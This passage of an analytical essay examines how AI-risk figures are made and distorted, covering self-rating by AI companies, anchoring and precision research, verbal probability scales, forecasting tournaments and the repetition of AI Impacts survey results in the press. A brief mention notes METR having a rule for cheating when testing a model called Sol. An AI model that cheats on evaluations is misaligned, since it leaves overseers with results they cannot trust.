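METR tests other organisations' models, whereas a company that measures itself chooses the question, the data and the rater, and has an interest in the answer. In 2026 Anthropic published an index of how far AI has automated the company's research, using its own models as raters. The company's interest could bias such a figure in either direction, because a high figure advertises its models but may also alarm regulators. Companies and campaign groups that estimate the cost of a regulation usually have a clearer preference for a high or low figure.

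Suppose a company has a model rate 1,000 pieces of research work, and it rates 100 of them as led by AI. A year later, a newer model rates another 1,000 and puts the number at 200. AI may be leading twice as much of the work, or the newer model may apply a looser standard. The company could test this by having the newer model rate the old batch. If it rates 150 of those as led by AI, half of the apparent increase came from the change of model. A model may also share weaknesses with the AI whose work it rates, and miss the same mistakes. People outside the company could check for this by rating a sample without seeing the model's ratings.

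When an organisation discloses that it rated itself, readers know to be careful, but not how large the error is or which way it goes. METR's report on Sol has a similar limitation, because OpenAI had to review and approve it before publication. METR says that the review was meant to protect confidential information and didn't change any conclusions. But METR also says that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information, so nobody should treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The disclosure is unusually frank, but it doesn't show what would have happened to a more damaging report.

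Disclosure helps much more when other people can redo the work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to its analysis code and raw data. An outsider used the public data to build a different statistical model and published the results as *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. A statistician who works with METR replied that he had recently built a similar model, and agreed with the outsider's way of calculating 80% horizons. The AI Futures Project's public code let a stranger try 15 nanoseconds as an input. But recalculating can't correct a mistake in the 26 task lengths that METR estimated, because the code uses those estimates without checking them.

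### Evidence of fitting

An honest mistake can happen to favour the person who makes it, so a favourable mistake alone doesn't show fitting. It is more suspicious if an analyst changes a rule after seeing that the old one gives an unwelcome result, as NASA did with the turbine blades. By contrast, METR already had its rule for cheating before it tested Sol, and it reported the results under the alternatives.

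The direction of errors can also be evidence of fitting if there are enough of them. If honest mistakes are equally likely to push a figure up or down, the chance that eight unrelated ones all push the same way is 1 in 128. The corrections to the AI 2027 model moved its date later overall, but this is weak evidence because there were few corrections, and critics who think a date is too early will mostly look for mistakes that made it early. Mistakes in this field have also made dates too late. The AI Futures Project says that correcting some key inputs in researcher Tom Davidson's older, influential model moves its median date for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030.

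The reason given for a figure also matters, because an argument that would have led to the same figure whatever happened doesn't support it, even if the person who made it was sincere. NASA's argument that a vehicle with a crew must be very safe would have led to the same figure however many O-rings had eroded, but Ullian's estimate would have changed if 12 rockets had failed instead of 121.

It is much harder to show that analysts stopped checking because a result suited them, since this depends on what they would have done with a different result. AI 2027 presented its forecast without running its model backwards, so it didn't check the model enough. To show that the forecasters were fitting the date to a conclusion, a critic would need evidence that they would have checked harder if the model had given 2045. Only working notes, discarded versions and dated drafts could provide this.

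Analysts can guard against fitting a figure to a conclusion by making each judgment before they know how it affects the result. Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, later tried this. He estimated how much harder it is to go from one-hour tasks to four-hour tasks than from one week to four weeks, and made similar comparisons, without looking at how his answers would affect the model. One comparison implied that each doubling of task length takes 7% less time than the last, close to the original 10%. Another, for much longer tasks, implied 30%. He then used 8% for the next version, partly because 30% matched past data poorly and seemed too aggressive compared with other trends. Those are good reasons, but he gave them after he knew how each number would change the forecast.

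Even strong evidence of fitting doesn't show that anyone was dishonest. Feynman suggested that NASA's managers may have given the figure of 1 in 100,000 to assure the government of success so that it would keep funding them, or may have sincerely believed it because they and their engineers hardly communicated.

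## How readers respond to precise numbers

An analyst knows which rules she tried and which inputs she guessed, but most readers see only the final number. Critics of false precision assume that exact numbers impress readers more than they should. Psychologists have tested parts of this assumption since the 1970s, mostly with prices, trivia questions and official statistics, and the results only partly support it.

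### Anchors and exact digits

Tversky and Kahneman describe the best-known experiment on anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100 in front of participants, then asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and what the percentage was. The median answer was 25% in the group that got a 10 and 45% in the group that got a 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect. The article doesn't give the number of participants.

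Anchoring has replicated well in studies that ask people to compare a quantity with a given number before estimating it. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, reran a 1995 anchoring study with more than 6,000 participants in 36 samples. For example, they asked some participants whether New York is more than 1,500 miles from San Francisco and others whether it is less than 6,000, then asked both groups for the distance. All four anchoring questions produced larger effects than the original study. But the anchors weren't random, so participants could reasonably have taken them as hints.

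Numbers that people happen to see seem to influence their judgments much less than numbers they are asked to consider. Shanks, Barbieri-Hermitte and Vadillo (2020) tested an earlier claim that people will pay more for a meal at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17, and found no measurable effect. A survey that asks whether the risk from AI is above or below 10% is therefore more likely to shift people's answers than a number in a headline they scroll past.

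Janiszewski and Uy (2008), in *Precision of the Anchor Influences the Amount of Adjustment*, compared round anchors with exact ones. Participants saw the retail price of a television and guessed what it had cost the shop. Some saw $5,000, and others saw $4,988 or $5,012. Those who saw $5,000 guessed further below the retail price. Janiszewski and Uy think people adjust in larger steps from round numbers, so someone who starts at $5,000 thinks in hundreds and someone who starts at $4,988 thinks in smaller amounts. They also found that Florida home sellers who asked for an exact price ended up closer to it, but this is weaker evidence because those sellers may know the market better.

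An exact number can also change what people think of the person who gave it. In *Show Me the Numbers* (Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer, 2014), participants saw other people's numerical estimates, some round and some exact. Participants thought the people who gave exact estimates were more confident, and preferred them as advisers.

Experts can react badly to too many digits. Loschelder, Friese and colleagues (2016), in *The Too-Much-Precision Effect*, ran five negotiation experiments with 1,320 amateurs and experts, including estate agents and jewellers. For amateurs, the more exact the opening price, the closer their counteroffers stayed to it. For experts, this was true only up to a point. Beyond it, they took the extra digits as a sign that the seller was incompetent, unless the seller gave a reason for them.

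Readers are usually right to treat an exact number as a sign of knowledge. Someone who says that a town has 8,412 inhabitants has probably looked it up. The habit misleads readers when the digits come from arithmetic on guesses, because multiplying and averaging produce decimals however poor the inputs are. For example, the probabilities Carlsmith assigned to his six premises multiply to exactly 5.1376%, which he reported as about 5%.

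### How people read "unlikely"

When a probability is expressed in words, readers have to supply the number. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave a force of exiles about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts how the chiefs told President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report thought people would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

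People who approve a sentence together may still disagree about what it means. In 1951, American intelligence officials wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of those officials, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. He reported in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Official scales assign probabilities to words such as "unlikely", but they don't always match ordinary usage. One scale that American intelligence has used divides probabilities into seven equal bands and puts "unlikely" at about 29% to 42%. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) uses a review of earlier studies which found that people, on average, take "unlikely" to mean 16%, "very likely" 85% and "almost certain" 86%. The scale puts the last two phrases in separate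 bands. Readers could memorise the official meanings, but that would be hard with the US Defense Intelligence Agency's version, which has 34 terms.

In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) built scales of probability words from evidence about what people take the words to mean. Readers understood these scales better than the ones that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the American and British intelligence services were using.

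Small risks are harder to express in words. In the same review, "very unlikely" meant 8% on average and "almost never" meant 3%. Ordinary English has no settled phrases for 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, so when an AI developer calls the risk of a catastrophe that could kill millions of people "very low", readers can't tell which the developer means.

### Officials who received numbers instead of words

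Intelligence agencies have often defended using vague words by arguing that numbers would make a guess look like a measurement. If so, decision-makers who receive numbers should be more willing to act and less interested in further evidence. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this on 407 national security officials, mostly American military officers, in two groups of 208 and 199. They also ran the experiment online with 1,458 members of the public.

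Participants read about a fictional operation, such as a raid to free hostages in Syria. Half read that the hostages were "likely" to be in the building, and half read that there was a 65% chance. The first group also saw the story's other probabilities in words, and the second saw them as numbers. Participants used seven-point scales to rate their support for the operation and for waiting to gather more information.

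Average support for action was lower when people saw numbers instead of words. In the smaller group of officials, it fell from 5.33 to 4.52, while support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Support for action fell by 0.45 among the public. It fell by only 0.10 in the larger group of officials, which could easily be chance. People who saw numbers were also more willing to wait for information, the opposite of what the agencies feared.

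Some of this caution may come from the translation between words and numbers. The verbal version of the raid said that civilian casualties were "unlikely", but the numerical version gave a 35% chance. If participants read "unlikely" as something like 16%, the numerical version described a more dangerous raid, and they had good reason to support it less. Participants saw the scale of seven terms, which would have helped them, but it didn't show percentages. Friedman and colleagues say they don't know whether the caution came from thinking harder about risk or from distrust of numbers.

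The experiment also provides little evidence about false precision in the strict sense. It compared verbal probabilities with round numbers such as 50%, 65% and 80%, and didn't test 65% against 64.7%. Both versions warned that the analysts' judgments were subjective and based on incomplete information. A fair conclusion is that round numbers with a clear warning didn't make officials reckless.

People did make less accurate estimates when they had to give numbers themselves. In a second experiment, the larger group of officials and 1,561 members of the public answered 35 questions, such as what the chances were that Russia's economy grew in 2014. Some answered in percentages and others chose from the seven phrases. Error scores were 14% worse for officials who used percentages and 11% worse for members of the public who did. People who used percentages gave more extreme answers, and those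 answers were wrong too often. One possible reason is that someone who feels nearly sure starts from 100% and comes down to 95%, while the phrase "very likely" can cover anything down to about 80% or below.

The size of the penalty depends on how the researchers convert phrases into numbers, and it falls to 6% for officials when they use the average readings from the earlier review. The penalty also came mostly from the weakest participants, and those who scored better than the median showed no significant difference. Training may help the rest. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a later study of 1,894 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

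### Ranges and trust

Organisations that leave out the uncertainty in a figure often fear that including it would make readers trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In the first, 1,122 participants read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text said that an estimated 1,484,000 people in Britain were out of work. One group saw only that number. Another also saw a minimum of 1,413,000 and a maximum of 1,555,000, and a third read that there was some uncertainty and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

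| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Number only | Number with range | Number with verbal warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range barely affected trust, and its small effect on trust in the number was not statistically significant. The verbal warning lowered trust in the number by one point and trust in the writers by less. In a second experiment, it again lowered trust in the number but not in the source. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) later tested ranges around COVID-19 statistics on 10,519 people. The ranges slightly lowered trust in the number and did not change trust in the source.

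AI Impacts, which publishes AI risk figures, concludes from these results in its *Paper Summary* that it is fine to express uncertainty in numbers when talking to the public. That is probably right for unemployment, but the ranges in AI risk are far wider. The unemployment range ran about 5% either side of the estimate. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, the middle half of the AI experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%, so the top was 48 times the bottom. The trust experiments also dealt with facts about the present and past, which someone could in principle check, not forecasts.

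Readers may pay little attention to how wide a range is. In the second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved the unemployment range for some participants and doubled it for others, and they judged the number about equally uncertain in each case. If that carries over to AI, publishing a range would tell readers that a figure is uncertain but might not tell them how uncertain.

### When extra digits carry information

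The strongest evidence for precise numbers comes from forecasts that were later checked against what happened. Between 2011 and 2015, the Good Judgment Project collected predictions from volunteers for a tournament sponsored by US intelligence. The questions had definite answers, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. Friedman, Baker and colleagues took 888,328 of these forecasts, made by 1,832 people on 380 questions, and rounded them as if the forecasters had used words instead of numbers. On a scale with three equal bands, for example, a forecast of 90% became 83.3%, the midpoint of the top band. They then measured how much this rounding worsened the error scores.

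| How they rounded the forecasts | Error score, all forecasters | Error score, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Two bands, like "we judge that" | 31.4% worse | 562% worse |
| Three bands, like low, medium and high confidence | 11.8% worse | 236% worse |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% worse | 40.4% worse |
| Seven unequal bands, the official scale from 2015 | 0.7% worse | 6.1% worse |

Superforecasters, here the top 2% of participants each year, lost the most accuracy when their forecasts were made less precise. Their losses look very large in percentage terms partly because their errors were small to begin with. Everyone else lost very little accuracy when seven well-chosen phrases replaced exact percentages, so the case for exact percentages rests mainly on the results of skilled forecasters.

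The error score in the table is the Brier score, the average squared error, which counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. If events of a certain type happen with probability p and a forecaster always says q, the average score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The second part is the penalty for stating the wrong number. Suppose a forecaster gives 2% to each of a large batch of events, and 2% of them happen. Her average score is 0.0196. Rounding to seven equal bands turns her 2% into 7.1% and raises the score to about 0.0222, which is 13% worse. But if she was overconfident and 7% of the events happened, the same rounding would improve her score.

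In the tournament, rounding the most extreme forecasts of people who were not superforecasters made their scores worse on average but slightly better at the median. Under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, rounding improved both the average and the median. So the extra digits in extreme forecasts were informative when they came from people with proven skill, but often reflected overconfidence when they came from others.

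People don't need to be mathematicians to benefit from precision. Once forecasting skill was taken into account, education and numeracy did not predict who lost accuracy through rounding, but an hour of training and working in a team both did. Even superforecasters could reliably use only about 11 probability bands on average, each roughly nine percentage points wide. That estimate is deliberately cautious, and finer distinctions matter more near 0% and 100%, but it does not support distinctions of half a percentage point in the middle of the scale.

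Some people reject any probability for a one-off event. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) describe the reply that every event is unique in some way, and that whether it looks unique depends on what you compare it with. The tournament partly supports that reply, because it also asked about one-off events, such as a particular North Korean test. Its forecasts could be checked because there were hundreds of questions and the answers came soon. Forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before a question closed.

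The formula can show whether 2% was a better estimate than 7% only over a batch of events, and human extinction can happen at most once. The tournament therefore shows that people can make fine distinctions about near-term politics, but not that anyone can do so for a catastrophe decades away.

### 99.999999% and 30.5%

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist and AI safety researcher at the University of Louisville, has given some of the most exact-looking figures for the risk of AI catastrophe. Business Insider's *Why this AI researcher thinks there's a 99.9% chance AI wipes us out* (2024) put his estimate at 99.9%, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) put it at 99.99%. A headline in TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* gave 99.999999%. All three round to 100%, but they imply survival chances of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million, respectively.

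Yampolskiy explains the nines in an interview, Info-Tech Research Group's *Roman Yampolskiy*. When the interviewer suggested 99.99%, he answered "Keep adding nines". He said that he kept meeting people who expected doom for reasons independent of his own, and that each one logically added another nine. Each extra nine divides the chance of survival by ten. Adding one is correct only if the new reason would give a 90% chance of extinction even if all the earlier reasons were mistaken. Reasons that share a premise, such as that nobody can control a superintelligent system, don't meet this condition.

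He also said that he could be wrong because one of his arguments might contain a mistake, which is hard to reconcile with eight nines. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that his argument fails, and humanity would then have an even chance of surviving, the chance of survival is at least 1 in 2,000. His estimate can then be at most 99.95%, so the later nines are better read as emphasis.

If the experiments on exact numbers apply here, readers will correctly take the nines in Yampolskiy's estimate to mean that he is very confident. They would be wrong to infer that he has the evidence to justify that confidence. Specialists might react like the experts in the negotiation experiments and take him less seriously.

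Readers more easily overlook a decimal in the middle of the scale. The Irish Times, drawing on a book by the philosopher Carissa Véliz, reports that in 2023 nine "expert forecasters" put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%. If that is an ordinary average, one forecaster lowering their answer by 4.5 points would remove the half-point. If the answers also typically differed from their average by 20 points, a similar group of nine could easily have produced 24% or 37%. Writing 30% would lose nothing, and listing the nine separate answers would tell readers much more.

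The same article sets 30.5% beside the 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 from the 2022 tournament. The two figures concern different outcomes and different dates, but a reader could easily take them as conflicting answers to the same question. Véliz takes the wide spread of predictions as a sign that "we are clueless". That is a reasonable response to the spread, but a reader who saw only the 30.5% would have no reason to respond that way.

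Some individuals publish even more digits. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* followed an essay from about a year earlier in which the same writer gave 3.38%. The large change is not necessarily a fault, since new evidence should move a forecast. But the tournament data provide no evidence that a person can distinguish 17.42% from 17%, or even from 15%, on a question like this.

None of the experiments described here showed readers a probability of AI catastrophe and measured how they responded. The closest, the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of college graduates, tested how examples and answer formats affect people's own estimates, not how people react to someone else's. A direct test would be cheap. Researchers could show different groups 30%, 30.5%, a range from 5% to 60%, or the word "possible", all attributed to the same forecasters. They could then ask each group for its own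 estimate, how much evidence it thinks the forecasters had, and whether it would support a costly law.

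## How a statistic loses its caveats as it is repeated

Most readers find a risk figure in a news story, speech or briefing and never see the original publication. Each writer who repeats the figure can leave out some of its conditions, and the resulting change in the claim's meaning is called citation drift.

Suppose the engineer who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% writes that the risk is "between 1% and 15% within ten years, if developers don't slow down". A colleague quotes him in a blog post but omits the condition. A reporter reads the post and writes that "experts" see a risk of up to 15%. A policy paper then gives the risk as 15% and cites the reporter. Nobody has lied or added any evidence, but the condition, the ten-year period and the range are gone, one engineer's estimate has been attributed to several experts, and the policy paper's footnote leads to a news story instead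 of to him.

### Citation distortion in medicine

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced a medical claim through the 242 papers that discussed it and their 675 citations about it. The claim, stated in many papers, was that beta amyloid, a protein that injures the brain in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in the muscle fibres of patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, and damages them.

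Ten of the papers contained experimental data on the claim. Four supported it, all from one laboratory, and six weakened it. Three of those six, from independent laboratories, examined 35 patients. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and no more than five in each of the others, although such samples typically contain thousands of fibres. The four supporting papers received 94% of the 214 citations to the data, more than 20 times as many per paper as the other six.

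Some writers did cite unfavourable data but changed what it meant. One study had found no trace of the relevant proteins in three of five patients and traces in only a few fibres of the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirming the claim. Over ten years, those three citations grew into 7,848 chains of papers, each citing the one before. Writers also restated guesses as facts. One paper suggested that certain deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease, and a later one cited it when stating, without qualification, that the deposits come before other damage.

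The claim spread mostly through review articles. About 63% of citation chains ran through one review, which contained no data of its own, so a doctor who looked up the reference would have found a respectable article making the same claim. Greenberg also obtained nine grant proposals funded by the US National Institutes of Health, and eight contained similar distortions.

He studied how the belief spread, not whether it was true, and one claim can't show how common the pattern is. Later work suggests the pattern recurs, though often in a milder form. *Selective citation in scientific literature*, a study of research on the chemical bisphenol A, found that papers that reported harm to human health were 1.5 times as likely to be cited as papers that did not. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes surgeons who cited one another heavily in support of an operation, while only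 two papers cited an article that questioned the operation.

Statistics that guide policy also lose their caveats. Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025), in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, traced the claims that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and takes 70% of the fresh water people withdraw. They collected 3,693 documents and found that only about 1.5% of those cited in support contained original data. The earliest source with data for the 40% was a forecast of the share of the grain supply that would have to come from irrigation in 2000. One writer shortened "40–45%" to "40%", and another reported a share of calories as a share of food.

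A hedged statement became definite in about 9% of the citation chains, and the reverse happened in about 8%. Repetition mainly made the numbers look better supported than they were. When Puy and colleagues recalculated them from the available data, the crop share ranged from 18% to 50% and the water share from 45% to 90%. By then the World Bank had used the 70% figure to argue that water would have to be moved from irrigation to cities and industry.

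### Half of AI researchers

The best-known statistic about AI extinction risk comes from a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, the research project that Katja Grace leads. AI Impacts wrote to about 4,271 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences in 2021, and 738 (17%) replied. The survey asked about catastrophe in three ways.

| What the 2022 survey asked | Who answered | Median answer |
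|---|---|---|
| Divide 100% among five long-run effects of human-level AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | Most respondents | 5% for "extremely bad" |
| How likely are AI advances to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 149 people | 5% |
| How likely is human inability to control AI to cause that outcome? | 162 people | 10% |

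AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) warns that a median of 5% does not mean that 5% of researchers expect disaster. For the first question, 48% of respondents gave "extremely bad" a chance of at least 10%, and the average answer was 14%.

In March 2023 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, told audiences that half of AI researchers believed there was at least a 10% chance of humans going extinct because we couldn't control AI. The figure came from the third question, but they left out the words "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" and described half of the 162 people who answered as half of all AI researchers.

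That month they also published an essay in the *New York Times* with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. It kept the words about disempowerment but lost other details. It reported that half of more than 700 "top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies" had given a chance of 10% or more. The survey had invited people who had published at a conference, and many of those work at universities or are still students. The essay also applied the median from the 162 to the whole group, and left out that the 162 had been asked about losing control.

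Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, checked the claim the following month and pointed out that only 162 people had answered the question behind it. Half of that group is 81 people, far fewer than half of the profession.

### Why only 162 people answered

Mitchell's number was right, but its explanation was lost as critics repeated it. AI Impacts wanted to ask more questions than one person would sit through, so it showed each question to a random group, and most respondents never saw the one behind Mitchell's number. Some took the number to mean that about four in five had skipped the question, perhaps because they thought it was silly.

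Random selection makes a small group much more informative than it looks. If half of a random sample of n people give some answer, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

The 95% margin of error is 7.7 percentage points for 162 people, and it would have been 3.6 for all 738. The campaigners' "half" could therefore have been anywhere from 42% to 58% if everyone had answered, but it was very unlikely to have been 10%.

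This formula covers only the step from the 162 to the 738, not the 3,533 researchers who never replied. The true share giving 10% or more would be about 9% if all the non-responders would have answered below 10%, and about 91% if they all would have answered 10% or more. Neither extreme is plausible, but the width of the range shows that the 17% response rate was a bigger weakness than the 162, and assessing its effect takes a different kind of evidence.

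Grace's 2025 reply to critics for AI Impacts mostly used the 2023 survey. That survey invited authors from six conferences and journals instead of two, and 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. This suggests that few people can have quit in protest at the questions about extinction. Even if the least worried 5% had dropped out and another 5% of the least worried had skipped the extinction question, the median estimate would still have been 5%.

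How worried people already were may still have affected whether they took part. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and respondents in the final round of the previous survey had received $50. Grace's best evidence is from people who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, a subject that only about 10% of respondents called a particular interest. Those who had thought little about it are unlikely to have signed up because they feared extinction, and their median was also 5%.

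These checks make it hard to believe that a few alarmed researchers produced the 5%. They are less able to detect a subtler bias. Someone who thinks forecasting AI is a waste of time may ignore an invitation about the future of AI even if it barely mentions risk, and the survey then has no record of their views. AI Impacts did compare participation and answers across some groups. Women were about two-thirds as likely to take part as the average researcher and tended to give less extreme answers. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to take part, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction, so their underrepresentation would have lowered the result.

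The questions covered extinction and outcomes that would be about as bad, and some respondents wrote in that they had other disasters in mind. Grace thinks shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead people, and she suspects that literal extinction may account for a small part of the probability. The missing words about disempowerment therefore matter more than the 162 when people repeat the statistic.

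The answers to the two questions are also inconsistent. Extinction caused by losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction caused by AI in any way, yet in 2022 the question about control had the higher median, 10% compared with 5%. The two random groups may have differed by chance, or the phrase "human inability to control" may have made people picture the disaster more vividly. Anyone who cites the 10% instead of the 5% may therefore be citing a figure that the wording raised.

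### What the headlines did with 5%

Newspapers reported the 2023 results in January 2024. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the headlines as all versions of the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. TIME wrote more carefully that a majority gave at least a 5% chance to "human extinction or similarly severe outcomes".

Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* reports that a majority "thought there was a 5% chance the tech could pose an existential ...". Omitting "at least" implies that most researchers agreed on one number, though between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, had given 10% or more. The word "could" also makes the researchers sound calmer, because a 5% chance that AI *could* pose a threat is a chance of a possibility, which is much weaker than a 5% chance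 of catastrophe. A Gizmodo caption was even less accurate, describing a 10% chance that people will be unable to control "AI systems causing human extinction", which reads as if the extinction were already under way.

This could happen without anyone deliberately distorting the survey. The phrase "Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" is 12 words long, and a whole headline has room for about ten.

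### The fourth survey

AI Impacts carried out its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, describes the method in unusual detail. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies (10%). It analysed 1,580 of these after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the average was 18.3%.

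A report that researchers' fears had "doubled" would be misleading, even though the median did double. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median moves in jumps. Suppose 49 people out of 100 answer 10% or more and the other 51 answer 5%, which makes the median 5%. If two people move from 5% to 10%, the median doubles, although 98 people have not changed their minds. In the 2024 survey, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, barely enough to put the median at 10%. The share had been between 38% and 51% in 2023, so worry probably rose, but by less than a doubling suggests. The response rate had also fallen from 15% to 10%, so the people answering may have changed too.

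The median also hides a wide spread. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents to a December 2024 survey, apparently this one, gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

By then the campaigners' 2023 slogan had become almost accurate, since about half of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a comparable loss of human power. A careful writer would still say "respondents" instead of "AI researchers" and date the answers to 2024. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks the sample probably underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

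AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls the 2024 survey the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but the same page lists 2,778 respondents for 2023. Grace had made the claim about the 2023 survey, and AI Impacts seems to have left it in the description when the survey changed.

### Ten years become four

In September 2026, two Anthropic employees made statements that news reports soon combined. Jacob Coxon, who was resigning, wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but he gave no probability. Evan Hubinger, who works on the safety of the company's models, backed him and put the chance of human extinction at more than 10% within the next decade. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) included the ten-year period when it reported Hubinger's estimate.

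The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) also reported both statements correctly in its body. But the summary at the top said that Anthropic researchers estimated a more than 10% chance that AI "could wipe out humanity this decade". This combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's date and attributed one person's estimate to several researchers. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* opens with the claim that AI could exterminate humanity "within the decade", and gives Hubinger's ten-year timeframe a few lines later. It also says that the numbers "sounded precise".

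The phrases are easy to confuse, but they cover very different periods. "Within the next decade" runs to September 2036, while "this decade" ends at the end of 2030, about four years and four months after the two men wrote. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean about 4.4% by the end of 2030. A 10% chance by the end of 2030 would mean about 22% over ten years. Hubinger didn't give an estimate for 2030, though his would be closer to 10% if he thinks the danger is greatest in the next few years.

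Writers can keep a statistic's conditions without using much space. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, and notes that the cited statement had no time limit. It adds that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if governments don't regulate AI and companies don't coordinate a slowdown. These figures can't be ranked, because Williams may think regulation would greatly reduce the risk and Irving may be thinking of the whole century. A chart that left out the conditions would make Williams look somewhat more worried.

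Repetition can also reduce a range to one number. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises a newspaper's survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts. The three most pessimistic, all mathematics professors in Gothenburg, put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 60% to 80%. The article gives the whole range, but its web address mentions only 80%. Someone who sees only the link would learn the top of the three highest estimates and miss the respondents who thought the risk was low or refused to estimate it.

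### Europol's 90% and Compton's three in a million

Sometimes a number gets its authority from the institution or famous person who repeated it. In a 2022 report on deepfakes, Europol, the European Union's police agency, wrote that experts estimated that as much as 90% of online content might be synthetic by 2026. Europol took the figure from a 2020 book by Nina Schick, a writer on deepfakes, and made no measurements of its own. Others then repeated the 90% as Europol's own forecast, often without "as much as" or "might", so a reader could reasonably assume that it was based on police data.

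The claim is also hard to check against events, because "online content" could mean the number of pages, the hours of video or what people look at. A million machine-written pages that nobody opens would raise the machine-written share of pages but not the share of what people look at.

The physicist Arthur Compton, who helped run the American atomic bomb project, is often said to have calculated a three-in-a-million chance that the first bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The number comes from a magazine article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, after interviewing him. In her account, Compton would have stopped the project if the calculated risk had been higher than three in a million, and it came out slightly lower. The figure was therefore a limit that Compton chose, and later writers turned it into the result of a calculation. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists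 at Los Alamos, later denied that there had ever been any chance of such a disaster.

The story returned in 2025, when the physicist Max Tegmark urged AI companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligent system before building one. The *Guardian* reported that Compton had put the odds at slightly less than one in three million, which is about a ninth of three in a million. The two phrases use nearly the same words, and readers have no ordinary experience of such a risk to help them notice the swap.

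Buck's article is weak evidence for any number, because she wrote it many years after the event and doesn't show how the figure was calculated. But it is good evidence that Compton thought a limit was necessary. Tegmark's proposal depends only on that, so his argument would be just as strong without the three-in-a-million figure.

### When language models repeat the figure

Published figures now also pass into AI systems. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes an experiment in which 241 language models from 33 developers each answered the AI Impacts question five times. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human researchers.

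A headline could present this as 241 new opinions that agree with the experts. The paper says the answers are not independent judgments and probably reflect both the models' training data, which includes published polls, and the choices developers made when training the models to behave well. If so, the agreement is evidence of how widely people have repeated the figure, and it would be a mistake to count it as further evidence about extinction. Each of Greenberg's review articles likewise looked like further support for a claim but added no data.

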